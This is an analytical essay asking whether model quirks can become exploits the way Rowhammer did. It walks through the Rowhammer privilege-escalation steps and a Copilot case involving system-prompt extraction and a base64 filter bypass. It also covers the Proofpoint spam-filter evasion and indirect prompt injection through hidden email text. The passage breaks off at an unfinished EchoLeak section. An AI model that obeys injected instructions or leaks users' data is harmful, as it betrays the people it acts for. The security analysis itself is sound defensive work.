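# Hardware faults, model quirks and exploits: where the comparison holds and where it fails

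## What is being compared, and what is the comparison meant to show?

Rowhammer is a defect in computer memory chips. When a program reads the same row of memory cells many thousands of times in quick succession, bits in the neighbouring rows can flip between 0 and 1, although no program has written to them. Chip makers had known about such disturbances since the first commercial memory chips and treated them as a quality problem, to be solved with better insulation between cells and factory tests. In March 2015 two security researchers published a program that started with no special rights and used the flips to take full control of the computer.

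Machine learning models, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition, learn their behaviour from examples instead of following written rules. Like hardware, they sometimes do things nobody intended, and their developers mostly treat these quirks as quality problems. The comparison is meant to warn that some quirks may turn out to be exploitable, as Rowhammer did. Sceptics reply that Rowhammer was useful to attackers in several ways that a chatbot's strange answer is not.

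### The vocabulary

Both sides of the comparison use terms from computer security, which a row of lockers at a swimming pool can explain. Each customer rents a locker. One batch of lockers has a weak point. If somebody slams door 12 hard and often enough, the latch on locker 13 slips.

The slipping latch is a fault, a physical or computational error that makes a system depart from its intended behaviour. It can occur without an attacker. A customer in a hurry can set it off, and the pool gets a complaint about wet towels on the floor. The locked door of locker 13 is a trust boundary, a line across which one party's data or commands should not take effect without a check, which here is the key. Privilege is authority that some people have and others lack. A customer may open one locker, while the attendant has a master key that opens them all. If the attendant leaves the master key in locker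 13, the key becomes a privileged target, something worth reaching that lies behind a trust boundary.

A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. At the pool, the attacker might be a paying customer who has no tools, can slam his own locker door all day, and wants other people's belongings. Under that threat model the slipping latch is a vulnerability, a flaw that the attacker could use. If the same lockers were in a family's garage, where everybody may open every door, the latch would still slip but would only be a nuisance.

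An exploit is a procedure that uses a flaw to gain something its user is not authorized to have. Here the thief rents 12 and 13, discovers that 13 slips, hands 13 back, waits for the attendant to put the master key there, and slams door 12. His chances depend on reproducibility, which is how reliably the same action causes the same fault. If he first demonstrated the trick to the manager, that would be a proof of concept.

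### Rowhammer as a memory fault

A computer's main memory (dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM) stores each bit in a cell, as charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so a circuit called the memory controller recharges every cell at a regular interval, by default 64 milliseconds. The cells are arranged in rows. To read from a row, the controller raises the voltage on a wire that runs along it, copies the whole row into a buffer, and lowers the voltage again before switching to another row.

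Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, showed that repeatedly opening and closing a row of memory can cause errors in nearby rows. Each voltage swing makes some cells in those rows leak charge slightly faster, and after enough swings a cell loses its value before its next recharge. On one memory module 139,000 openings were enough, and a controller running at full speed can make about 1.1 million in the 64 milliseconds between recharges. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Intel Labs, tested 129 modules from three manufacturers and produced errors in 110 of them, including every module made in 2012 and 2013.

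Their test program is a few instructions long. It alternately reads two addresses in different rows of the same bank (a block of memory that can have only one row open at a time), so the controller has to keep closing one row to open the other. Between reads, the program clears both values from the processor's cache, a small, fast store of recently used data, so that each read has to go to memory. This flipped 22,871 bits over two runs on a machine with an Intel Haswell processor, and 59 on an AMD Piledriver machine, which accessed memory more slowly. A control program that read a single address flipped none, because the row stayed open.

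None of these instructions requires special privileges, but Kim and colleagues ran the program inside a memory-testing tool, which bypassed the address translation that an operating system normally provides. They demonstrated a fault, but its ability to cross a trust boundary was an inference from their observation that neighbouring rows usually belong to different pages, and so possibly to different programs.

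The 2014 paper described Rowhammer as a security risk, although retellings tend to say that everyone treated it as a reliability problem. Kim and colleagues wrote that a malicious program could use the errors to breach memory protection, and that with some engineering effort their own code might become an attack that "hijacks control of the system". They left that work to others. Their later summary, *RowHammer* (2016), goes further and describes the errors as an easily exploitable security threat, but it appeared after someone had already exploited them.

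The label fits better for the industry, but the evidence is indirect. Intel had filed patent applications on "row hammer" in 2012, and a standard for mobile memory already included countermeasures. Seaborn and Dullien (2015), on the blog of Google's security research team, Project Zero, inferred from that standard that vendors had known of the problem for a while and "may have considered" it only a reliability issue. They had found no public discussion of the problem's security implications apart from the 2014 paper.

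Seaborn and Dullien were more definite that summer in the abstract of a conference talk, *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges* (Seaborn and Flake, 2015; Halvar Flake is the name Dullien uses in security circles). They wrote that most people still treated Rowhammer as a reliability issue even after the possibility of attacks had been raised in the earlier paper. They thought this was because nobody could predict which bit would flip, which made an exploit look impractical.

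Mutlu (2023), in *Retrospective*, adds that one conference rejected the 2014 paper and two of six reviewers at the next one voted against it. He does not give their reasons, so the rejections are weak evidence that the field had dismissed the security claim.

### From a flipped bit to control of the machine

The exploit depends on the page table, a list the operating system keeps for each program of where its memory is physically stored. Many programs share one physical memory, and the operating system keeps them apart by letting each program use only its own private virtual addresses, never physical ones. Memory is divided into 4-kilobyte blocks called pages. Each entry in the page table records the location of one page, for example that the program's page 7 is in physical block 1000, along with a few bits that set permissions. The processor uses the table to translate every address the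 program accesses.

This is also how memory protection works. If none of a program's entries points to a block, the program cannot refer to that block. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, may write entries, and it runs with full authority over the machine.

Page tables, however, are stored in the same DRAM as everything else. If the lowest bit flips in the entry that holds the number 1000, the entry becomes 1001. If the bit worth 128 flips instead, the entry becomes 872. The processor uses the altered number just as it would have used the original, so the program accesses a block that the kernel never gave it.

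Seaborn and Dullien's four-step attack assumed only that the attacker could run an ordinary program on a Linux machine with vulnerable memory.

1. **Find a weak cell.** The program asks for a large stretch of memory and hammers random pairs of addresses inside it, looking for flipped bits. On a machine with 16 banks, one random pair in 16 falls into the same bank, which is often enough. Many flips are useless. A page table entry is 64 bits long, and a cell that corresponds to the top bit of the block number would produce an address beyond the end of memory, so the program passes over it and goes on looking. All of this happens in memory that the program owns, so it has crossed no boundary yet. What it has gained is the knowledge that a particular cell flips, and the knowledge is worth having because such a cell tends to flip again (about three in four of those that Kim and colleagues tracked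 failed in all ten rounds of testing). This step meets the condition of a repeatable fault.

2. **Get a page table placed on it.** The program hands the page with the weak cell back to the kernel, and at the same time makes the kernel need an enormous number of page tables. It does this by mapping one file into its address space again and again. The contents of the file take up room once, but every mapping needs page tables of its own, and on the test machine 3 gigabytes of them took about three seconds. The kernel looks for free pages to put them in and will probably pick up the one it has just got back. This step meets the condition of a privileged target: the data that decides what the program may reach now lies on a cell that the program knows how to flip. At the pool, the thief has returned locker 13 and the attendant has put the master key in it.

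3. **Flip a bit in an entry.** The program can no longer read or write the page with the weak cell, but it can still hammer the rows beside it. If the cell flips, an entry changes that only the kernel had the right to change. Here the fault crosses the trust boundary. The program cannot see the flip, so it looks for the consequences. Beforehand it wrote a marker at the start of every page of its file, and now it scans its mappings for a page where the marker is missing. If it finds none, the attempt has failed and it can try again.

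4. **Take control of memory.** A missing marker means that an entry now points to some other physical block. Because the program has filled most of the memory with its own page tables, that block is probably one of them. The program can then edit one of its own page tables through an ordinary address. It writes a new entry, scans once more to find which of its addresses has changed, and from then on can point that address at any block in the machine. Seaborn and Dullien used this to overwrite the start of a small network tool, ping, which Linux runs with administrator rights whoever starts it. They put in code of their own and ran it.

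Filling memory in the second step brings a page table onto the weak cell and makes a blind jump to another block likely to land on something useful. Neither effect depends on Linux, and Seaborn and Dullien expected the method to carry over to other operating systems. They acknowledged that their test machine was not busy and that a program already confined to a sandbox (a restricted environment for untrusted code) might need more work to do the same. Fifteen of the 29 laptops they tried produced flips, and machines of the same model sometimes gave different results.

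Their other exploit shows that the three conditions are less strict than they seem. It attacked Native Client, a Google system that checks machine code for dangerous instructions and then runs it in a sandbox. The program filled 250 megabytes with copies of an approved instruction sequence, hammered at random, and read its own code back to see whether a flip had turned a safe instruction into an unsafe one. It could use about 13% of the possible flips and kept hammering until it found one, and no cell had to flip twice. An attacker who can inspect each result and easily try again can rely on chance for much of what the kernel exploit achieved by planning.

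Other groups followed with attacks from web pages, phones and neighbouring virtual machines. Mutlu notes that a few used the bit flips to wreck the accuracy of machine learning models. Such attacks damage a model through its hardware, whereas the comparison concerns what models do when the hardware works.

### The argument and the reply

Put as premises, the warning runs like this:

1. Vendors treated some hardware faults, Rowhammer above all, as reliability problems.
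2. Researchers later built exploits on the same faults, which had not changed in the meantime.
3. So the lack of a known exploit had been poor evidence that those faults were harmless.
4. Machine learning models have quirks, unintended behaviours that people usually treat as a matter of quality and not of security.
5. The lack of a known exploit is no better as evidence about quirks than it was about hardware faults.
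6. So nobody may assume that a quirk is harmless because nobody has exploited it yet.

The hardware half of the comparison has already been published in almost this form. Seaborn and Dullien wrote that problems that look like mere reliability issues have often had serious security implications. They gave examples besides their own, including a 2003 paper on escaping from a Java virtual machine with random memory errors, and a bug that wrote a single zero byte one place too far and let an attacker go from a normal user account to administrator. "Often" is the judgement of people who write exploits for a living, and they give no count of the bugs that never led to an exploit. They also stated a version of the third premise, that testing can show a machine is vulnerable but cannot show that it is not.

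A more general form appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, which quotes the blog Freedom to Tinker on "harmless failures", cases where an adversary can cause something odd that does no direct damage. For example, companies used to send mail from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, assuming that replies went nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and received bounced messages, some with bank statements in them. The blog's advice is to remove such failures without first working out how they could do harm. Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, applies this advice to designing a future artificial general intelligence, which is a very different case from the everyday quirks of a chatbot.

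The nearest published equivalent for present-day machine learning is *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. It divides defences against hostile inputs into those that attackers have broken and those that nobody has yet tried hard to break. But it uses "exploit" in a wider sense than the Rowhammer case does. One of its main examples is a program trained to beat KataGo, a Go program of superhuman strength. The program won 97% of its games against KataGo after using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. An adversary can cause this failure at will, but the winner gains nothing that it lacked permission to have. The result supports the claim that opponents can find a model's weaknesses and trigger them on purpose, but it does not by itself show an exploit in the Rowhammer sense.

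The fourth and fifth premises are a reconstruction of what the move from memory chips to models has to assume. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) comes close to them by comparing attacks on language models with episodes from the history of computer security. It likens prompt injection, in which a model obeys text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction, to memory corruption, because both let an attacker write any valid input. But prompt injection was already a known attack by then, and the fifth premise has to cover behaviour that still counts as a mere defect.

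The sceptic's reply takes the same form:

1. Rowhammer became an exploit because its effects crossed a trust boundary, a privileged target lay within reach on the other side, and the attacker could make the fault repeat.
2. A fault that lacks any one of these stays a fault.
3. Many quirks lack all of them. The model gives a bad answer to the person who asked, the answer unlocks nothing, and the same question may get a different answer next time.
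4. So the history of Rowhammer is no reason to expect such quirks to become exploits, and anyone who expects it should point to the boundary, the target and the repeatable trigger.

The hardware papers contain all three parts of the first premise. Kim and colleagues described the broken boundary, while Seaborn and Dullien chose the target and said that repeatable flips are easier to exploit than random ones. The claim that all three are necessary is a reconstruction, and the Native Client exploit counts against the strict version of it because that exploit needed only one lucky flip.

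Security researchers have long made the demand in the last line, which they shorten to "POC || GTFO", meaning "produce a proof of concept or leave". *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, a post that recommends the habit to people working on AI alignment, begins with a related complaint that people easily recall the times when somebody predicted a change and it came, but forget the far more numerous times when things stayed as they were. Rowhammer is one of the cases that people easily recall.

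Sceptics can also question the threat model. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, compares the care needed in AI design to that needed in security, but notes that security assumes an intelligent adversary, which a well-made AI should not be.

It can be true both that we shouldn't assume a quirk is safe and that we have no reason to expect harm from it. The remaining disagreement is over whether anyone can tell in advance that the three conditions are missing, and the Rowhammer record doesn't fully support either side. The 2014 paper had already reported the broken boundary and measured how often cells failed again, so a sceptic who checked for those two conditions would have had early warning. The third condition, a valuable target within reach of the fault, was harder to see. An ordinary computer doesn't deliberately put a page table beside a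 weak cell that an attacker has chosen. The attacker had to arrange this by giving back a page of memory and creating a shortage. Anyone who asked in 2014 whether something valuable happened to lie next to the fault would usually have been told no. A fair test of a quirk therefore has to consider what an attacker could bring within its reach, as well as what is already there.

Four quirks put that test to work:

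- An image classifier gives the wrong label to a picture after changes too small for a person to notice.
- A language model that is reading a document for its user obeys an instruction that somebody else wrote into the document.
- A language model recites passages of its training data word for word, or nearly so.
- A language model that is writing code tells the programmer to install a software package that does not exist.

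## Does a flaw in a model on its own cross any trust boundary?

The sceptic starts by asking whether a flaw crosses a trust boundary, which is a sound place to start for most complaints about chatbots. Suppose someone coaxes a chatbot into writing an obscene limerick about their landlord, or gets a confident wrong answer about the boiling point of ethanol. The person who asked is also the one who reads the answer, and they could have written the limerick themselves. The exchange changes no other customer's conversation and gives the person no more authority over the company's computers.

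Seaborn and Dullien's Rowhammer program crossed no trust boundary while it was flipping bits only in its own memory, because an ordinary write could have changed those bits too. The sceptic claims that a chatbot's user never gets past that stage, however odd the answers become, because nothing in the conversation belongs to anyone else.

An unauthorized write to another program's memory also breaks a rule that the operating system is meant to enforce. Providers, by contrast, rarely promise that a chatbot will be right or polite, and many warn users that it may be wrong.

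### Microsoft and John Russell

This argument came up in a real dispute in January 2026. John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, had reported four problems in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. According to a second-hand account on TecnetOne, a company blog, Russell got Copilot to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places ahead of a conversation. He did this by typing instructions himself and also by prompt injection through material that the model reads. He got round a ban on certain file types by encoding a forbidden file in base64, which turns any file into plain text, and rebuilding it inside the session. He also ran commands in the isolated Linux environment that Copilot uses.

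Microsoft closed the cases, saying the findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to the blog HackingPassion. Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026) relays the explanation Microsoft gave Bleeping Computer. A report can fall outside the company's criteria if the reported behavior breaches no security boundary, affects only the environment of the person who reported it, or reveals only low-privilege information.

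In its published criteria for deciding which Windows flaws to fix, Microsoft defines a security boundary as "a logical separation between the code and data of security domains" that have different levels of trust. Its example is the separation between the kernel and ordinary programs, the boundary that Rowhammer crossed.

That definition is for an operating system. Microsoft's guide for AI products, *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*, bases severity on the effect on other people. Prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker extract another user's data, or act with another user's authority, without the victim doing anything, and Important if the victim has to click on something. It gets neither rating if the attacker can only influence what the model writes. Microsoft applies the same scale to altered images that fool a classifier. It classifies reports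 of offensive or false content separately, as in or out of scope, with no severity rating.

Under Microsoft's guide, extracting a system prompt by any means is not a vulnerability, but extracting another user's confidential input is one, rated Important. The technique might be identical, since both involve persuading a model to repeat text it has been given, but the rating depends on whose text it is.

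Under these rules, Russell's reports were always likely to fail, because the file was his own and went into his own session, and his commands ran inside an environment built to contain them. In the same month, Microsoft did patch a Copilot flaw called Reprompt, which let an attacker take another person's data. iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack* describes how a victim who clicked on a link to Copilot set off a prompt that the attacker had written into the link. Copilot then sent details such as the victim's conversation history to the attacker's server.

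Russell answered that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, rejected the same inputs. He took this to show that the problem lay in Microsoft's input checking, not in an unavoidable limit of language models. If he is right about Claude, he has a good reply to anyone who says that nothing can be done. But whether a flaw can be fixed doesn't determine whether it is a vulnerability. For example, some chatbots are better than others at declining to write obscene limericks, but writing one is not a vulnerability. Microsoft also can't rule out a vulnerability by calling the flaw unavoidable, because a flaw that nobody knows how to remove can still let an attacker in.

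Russell's stronger argument concerns the upload filter. Microsoft set that boundary itself, and a file it meant to keep out got through. The boundary lies between the user and the company, which the sceptic's picture of a person alone with a chatbot leaves out. How much the crossing matters depends on the filter's purpose. If the filter keeps dangerous files away from software on Microsoft's side, getting round it resembles finding a weak memory cell, which is of little use until the attacker finds something to do with it. If it only spares Copilot from formats that it handles badly, Russell gained almost nothing. The published accounts don't make clear which purpose the filter served.

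Leaks of the system prompt raise a similar difficulty. According to TecnetOne, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, holds that a leak does no harm by itself, but does if the prompt contains sensitive data or the operator relies on it to enforce a security rule. Attackers can often work out the rules anyway by watching how the model responds. 0DIN, which runs a programme that pays researchers for flaws in AI systems, treats a leak as a breach of confidentiality that could expose an organization's strategy or proprietary methods. Microsoft and 0DIN can agree on every technical fact about a leak and still judge it differently, because 0DIN counts the prompt as the operator's secret and Microsoft has announced that it isn't one.

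One weakness of the objection is that whether a quirk crosses a trust boundary depends partly on where the vendor draws the boundaries, and the vendor has an interest in the answer. Microsoft's line is still reasonable, and because it is public, researchers can predict the verdict before they send a report. But a finding that doesn't cross that line may still harm someone the vendor hasn't counted as a party.

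### Altered images and the attackers who don't need them

Computer vision researchers had a similar argument years earlier about image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. By 2018, dozens of papers had proposed defences against adversarial examples made with barely visible changes to pictures, and many called these examples a security threat. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed such papers in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* and found that most did not identify a realistic attacker.

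Well over fifty of the papers used much the same rules. The attacker receives a random picture *x* whose correct label is *y*, and may add a change *δ* to its pixels if the size of *δ*, measured by a formula called a norm, stays below a limit *ε*. The attacker looks for the *δ* that makes *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*) as large as possible, where *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from *y*. The attacker wins if the model no longer gives the label *y*. Under these rules, a defence is good if the attacker seldom wins.

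The limit on the size of a change is a poor stand-in for invisibility. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but usually counts as a large change. Gilmer and colleagues' more basic complaint was that they could not find any real system whose attacker would need the change to be invisible.

The usual example is a stop sign doctored so that a self-driving car fails to stop. A vandal could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. Since signs also blow over in the wind, the car's designers have to cope with missing ones anyway. A driver who wants to escape traffic cameras can coat the licence plate with a spray intended to overexpose the photograph. An intruder trying to get past a face-recognition camera and a guard would do better with a good prosthetic disguise than with glasses designed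 to fool the camera, because the disguise might fool the guard as well.

Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the best defence at the time for recognizing handwritten digits, which had survived many attempts to break it with small changes. They ignored that limit and altered the background as freely as they liked while leaving the digit alone, and the model got every picture wrong. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked. It took a median of six tries to cause an error and required no knowledge of the model. A person would still have read the digits without trouble.

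The paper's simplest attack is to submit unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong, as any model with a non-zero error rate eventually will. Many of the proposed defences made this attack easier because they increased the error rate on unaltered pictures. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his colleagues about how much that increase mattered. He argued that for security it matters more whether errors are easy to find, shared by several models and repeatable, and that an attacker can use a rare error if it is predictable. His view is closer to the Rowhammer record, where most memory cells never flipped and the exploit needed only one that did.

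Gilmer and colleagues did find real attackers once they dropped the demand for invisibility. They sorted them by what the attacker may submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| An invisible change to a picture that somebody else chose | None found |
| Any change that keeps the content recognizable | A pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that would not make a human onlooker suspicious | A banned person in disguise, walking past cameras and guards |
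| Anything that still delivers its payload | Spam, or malware that has to go on working |
| Anything at all | A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

In every row that has an example, the classifier stands between the attacker and something its operator wants to protect. The stop-sign classifier instead helps a car to drive, and the person with the bag never has to get past it.

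The 2018 paper reports a search that found no attacker who needs invisible changes, so a later case could overturn that result. It doesn't claim that misclassification is harmless, but it removes a lazy argument from the comparison with Rowhammer, that a model must be insecure because it can be fooled.

### Safety as a property of the deployment

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the point more generally. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the setting in which people use it. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may say that a deadline is close and ask the reader to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The harm is in the attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. A model that refused to write anything usable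 for phishing would have to refuse to write emails. They conclude that the main defences belong elsewhere, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, so a self-driving car comes with a specification of roads, weather and speed limits. Work on the most advanced AI models typically considers the model apart from any particular application.

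Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is about misuse, and they think its argument applies less strongly to hostile inputs such as prompt injection. They also allow that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are bad whatever anyone does with them. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply published that May, agrees with many of their points but objects to blanket statements, arguing that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the system around it. That correction seems right, but it weakens the boundary argument only slightly, because a safeguard inside a model can be useful whether or not the model's failures are vulnerabilities.

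If Narayanan and Kapoor are even roughly correct, the sceptic is half right. A wrong label or a rude answer crosses no trust boundary by itself, and anyone who calls it a vulnerability needs to describe the system in which it happens. But nobody can rule out a vulnerability by looking at the model alone either. The same face-recognition model can sort somebody's holiday photographs or unlock their phone. An error that is a nuisance in the album can let a thief into the phone, and no test of the model by itself would show the difference.

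Models differ from memory chips in how often they sit near a trust boundary. Nearly every laptop with vulnerable memory also has a kernel, page tables and programs that don't trust each other, so it already has a boundary that a flipped bit could cross. In a device that runs a single program for a single owner, the same flipped bit might only cause a crash. Vendors put models into a far wider range of products, and many of those have no trust boundary near the model.

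### When the model is the gate

A spam filter is a model whose output determines whether a stranger's message reaches an inbox, so the model is itself the check at the trust boundary. The same is true of a malware detector and the face unlock on a phone. In these systems, a misclassification can cross the boundary without any further step. If the filter labels a spammer's message "not spam", the message reaches the inbox, whereas Seaborn and Dullien needed three more steps to get from a weak memory cell to control of the machine.

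Filters miss things every day and nobody files a security report, because designers plan for misses. Gilmer and colleagues note that companies often deploy statistical malware detectors on the assumption that a determined attacker can fool them, and use them where attackers have little reason to try. A message that gets through by luck is an ordinary error, but a procedure for producing messages that get through would be an exploit. In 2019 researchers found such a procedure for a commercial filter.

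The product was Proofpoint Email Protection, which uses machine learning to score incoming mail. CVE, the catalogue of publicly known software vulnerabilities, lists the flaw as CVE-2019-20634. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, the US government's entry for it, describes how the flaw works. Proofpoint wrote its scores into email headers, the lines of technical information that most readers never open. The attack works as follows.

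1. **Collect the scores.** The attacker gathers emails that have passed through the filter and reads the score in each header. This gives a set of examples, each a message with the filter's verdict attached.
2. **Build a copy.** The attacker trains a second model to predict the score from the message. The copy need not work the way the original does inside, so long as it tends to give similar scores.
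3. **Study the copy.** The attacker can now find out what raises and lowers a score, as often as necessary, without sending Proofpoint anything.
4. **Write the email.** The attacker composes a message with the features that earn a good score, with the aim of delivering malicious mail.

Proofpoint's filter is the trust boundary between an outsider and the customer's employees, and a malicious email crosses it. The attacker didn't have to break into Proofpoint's servers or alter its model. The filter kept scoring emails as it was trained to, which makes this a purer case for the comparison than an attack that begins with a conventional software bug. The leaked scores did matter, because they gave the attacker examples. Proofpoint could cut off that supply by no longer printing the scores in the headers, but the model would be no harder to evade. OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-20634* links to the researchers'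 code, their slides from a 2019 security conference and two advisories from Proofpoint, so the vendor treated the flaw as a security matter.

According to the official description, an attacker could craft emails that score well "with a goal of delivering malicious emails". The description gives no success rate, so it is unclear how well the attack worked against real mail. Published attacks on models are seldom seen in actual crime.

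The entry fits the attack badly. The usual severity score for a vulnerability runs from 0 to 10 and adds up losses of confidentiality (somebody reads what they shouldn't), integrity (somebody changes what they shouldn't) and availability (something stops working). Intruder's *CVE-2019-20634* gives the flaw 3.7, which is low. That score includes a small loss of confidentiality, presumably for the leaked scores, and no loss of integrity. It leaves out the attack's goal, which is to get an email through. With a small loss of integrity added, the same formula gives 4.8, which is medium. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) lists the type of weakness as CWE-697, an incorrect comparison in a program, although the attack doesn't require a faulty comparison in Proofpoint's code. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* shows that the vendor, product and version fields all read "n/a" in part of the catalogue's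 own data.

### A flaw without a product

In March 2020, eleven days before that entry appeared, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and vendors handle newly found vulnerabilities, published a note, VU#425163, that covers a whole class of models. According to the note, an attacker who can influence the items to be classified can force a model trained by gradient descent into arbitrary misclassifications. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, adjusts a network's numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. Allen Householder, Jonathan Spring, Nathan VanHoudnos and Oren Wright, who wrote the note, therefore described the vulnerability as one in the algorithm. In the cases they knew of, finding an input that forced a misclassification took between seconds and weeks of ordinary computing time.

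Gilmer and colleagues would have objected to some of the examples in the note. In a 2019 demonstration on a closed road, stickers on the surface made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes, but someone willing to tamper with a road has cruder ways to do harm. In another example, glasses make a face-recognition system misidentify the wearer as someone the attacker chose. That is a security failure if the system opens a door and no guard is watching.

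The note uses a form designed for ordinary software flaws, and much of the form is empty. No vendors were notified, because the note describes no particular product. Every component of the severity score is blank and the total is 0, which would normally suggest a harmless flaw. The "Solution" section reports that no specific practical solution was known. It recommends training models on hostile examples, which makes attacks harder without ruling them out, and surrounding the model with other defences, as with any software.

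Each gap has the same source. A normal entry identifies a version of a product that somebody can patch, and its score estimates the damage when the flaw is used, but the damage from a wrong label depends on what the label controls. CERT/CC assigned a vulnerability to a whole class of models but could say only that the impact "will vary with the application", which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that safety is not a property of the model. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), a study of how companies receive reports of AI flaws, still describes many of these flaws as exploiting probabilistic systems and falling outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix.

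Class-wide flaws are not unusual in hardware, and Rowhammer was real even though no single product was to blame. The flaw in CERT/CC's note is also class-wide, so the note's empty fields do little to support the sceptic. But Rowhammer had a target that was nearly the same on every machine, and the note describes no such target. An attacker who could flip a bit in a page table entry on one laptop knew what that would let them do on the next.

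### Two parties, a line and something that crosses it

To judge whether a quirk is a vulnerability, one can start by identifying the two parties, the trust boundary between them, and what crosses it. The program that beat KataGo at Go involved two players, but it crossed no boundary because every winning move was legal. The filthy limerick involves only one party, so there is no boundary to cross.

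Russell's file is a harder case because he and Microsoft can fill in the first two blanks with the same words and still disagree about whether an upload filter counts as a trust boundary. In such a case, it helps to ask what the user can do afterwards that they couldn't do before, and to whom. Even when all the blanks can be filled in, as with the vandal and the passengers in the car, an attacker has no use for the quirk if they can cross the boundary as easily without it, for example by putting a bag over the stop sign, as Gilmer and colleagues describe.

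The answers apply to one deployment and can change even if the model doesn't. The chatbot that wrote the limerick involves only one party until its owner lets it read incoming email. After that, everyone who knows the address is a party, including the landlord.

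## What changes when a model reads untrusted text and can act?

Suppose the tenant lets the chatbot read his email, search his files and send replies for him. The landlord emails him about the boiler and adds a line, in white text on a white background, asking the chatbot to attach the tenant's latest bank statement to the reply. The tenant can't see the line, but the chatbot can read it because it receives the message's text without the colours. If it complies, the landlord gets a document that he had no right to see and could not have obtained himself.

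This is a prompt injection, which security researchers call indirect because the landlord never types into the chatbot. Like the limerick, it works because the right text can steer the model somewhere its developer didn't intend. The tenant has added a second person who can put text in front of the model. The tenant has also added tools, which are programs the model can start by writing a request in a set format. A model that can act through tools is called an agent.

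### One stream of text

A language model works on a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The developer's standing instructions, the tenant's request and the landlord's email all go into that one sequence. Developers can put markers around the email to show where the untrusted part begins and ends, and they can train the model to give their own instructions more weight. Both measures help, but the markers are also tokens, and the training only makes a good response more likely. A processor checks the page table before it lets a program access a block of memory, but a model has no comparable step that checks who wrote a sentence before the sentence affects what it does.

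SQL injection is a database weakness that looks similar, and programmers found a cure for it. An attacker types a fragment of database code into a box on a web page, such as the box for a surname, and the database runs it. The cure is to send the command with a placeholder for the surname, and to send the surname separately. The database then never treats anything typed in the box as part of the command.

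The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 against expecting to fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, explains that a database already handles commands and values differently, so a fix can enforce that distinction, whereas a model only predicts the next token. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix this as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection. He also fears a repeat of the decade of breaches that came before that fix, since companies are now building models into most of their applications.

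His argument shows that a model by itself offers no guarantee, but not that models usually fail. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attack cases against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without any added defence. None succeeded, compared with 36.1% against the older GPT-4.1. They warn that the GPT-5.5 result may reflect the attacks in their test, and that an attacker who adapts may do better.

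### The confused deputy

The danger of a program that acts for two people is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in a system directory because it kept statistics there. Users could also name a file of their own for its debugging notes. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. He had no right to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights, so the compiler wrote its notes over the billing records.

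Hardy found nothing wrong with the code that wrote the notes. The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own special permission, and had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use for each file. Obvious patches didn't work well. Blocking writes to the billing file would leave the other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and blocking writes to the whole directory would stop people who had a legitimate reason to put their notes there.

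Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and also carries permission to use it. A user who wants debugging notes gives the compiler a capability for the file where the notes should go. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability for that file to give.

The tenant's assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It has the tenant's authority over his files, but the landlord supplies some of the text that determines how it uses that authority. David C adapts Hardy's term, calling a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy knew exactly where the user's file name entered the compiler, so he could redesign that point, but in a model any part of the text might influence any part of the response.

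David C therefore advises designers to assume that anyone who can get text in front of the model can make it do whatever its tools allow, and to enforce limits in ordinary code, which doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If they can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice. He is wary of filters that look for suspicious phrases, because attackers can keep rewording their requests.

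An agent therefore often meets two of the sceptic's conditions from the start. Seaborn and Dullien had to get the kernel to put a page table on a weak memory cell, but the tenant connects his own files and mailbox because they make the assistant more useful.

### EchoLeak

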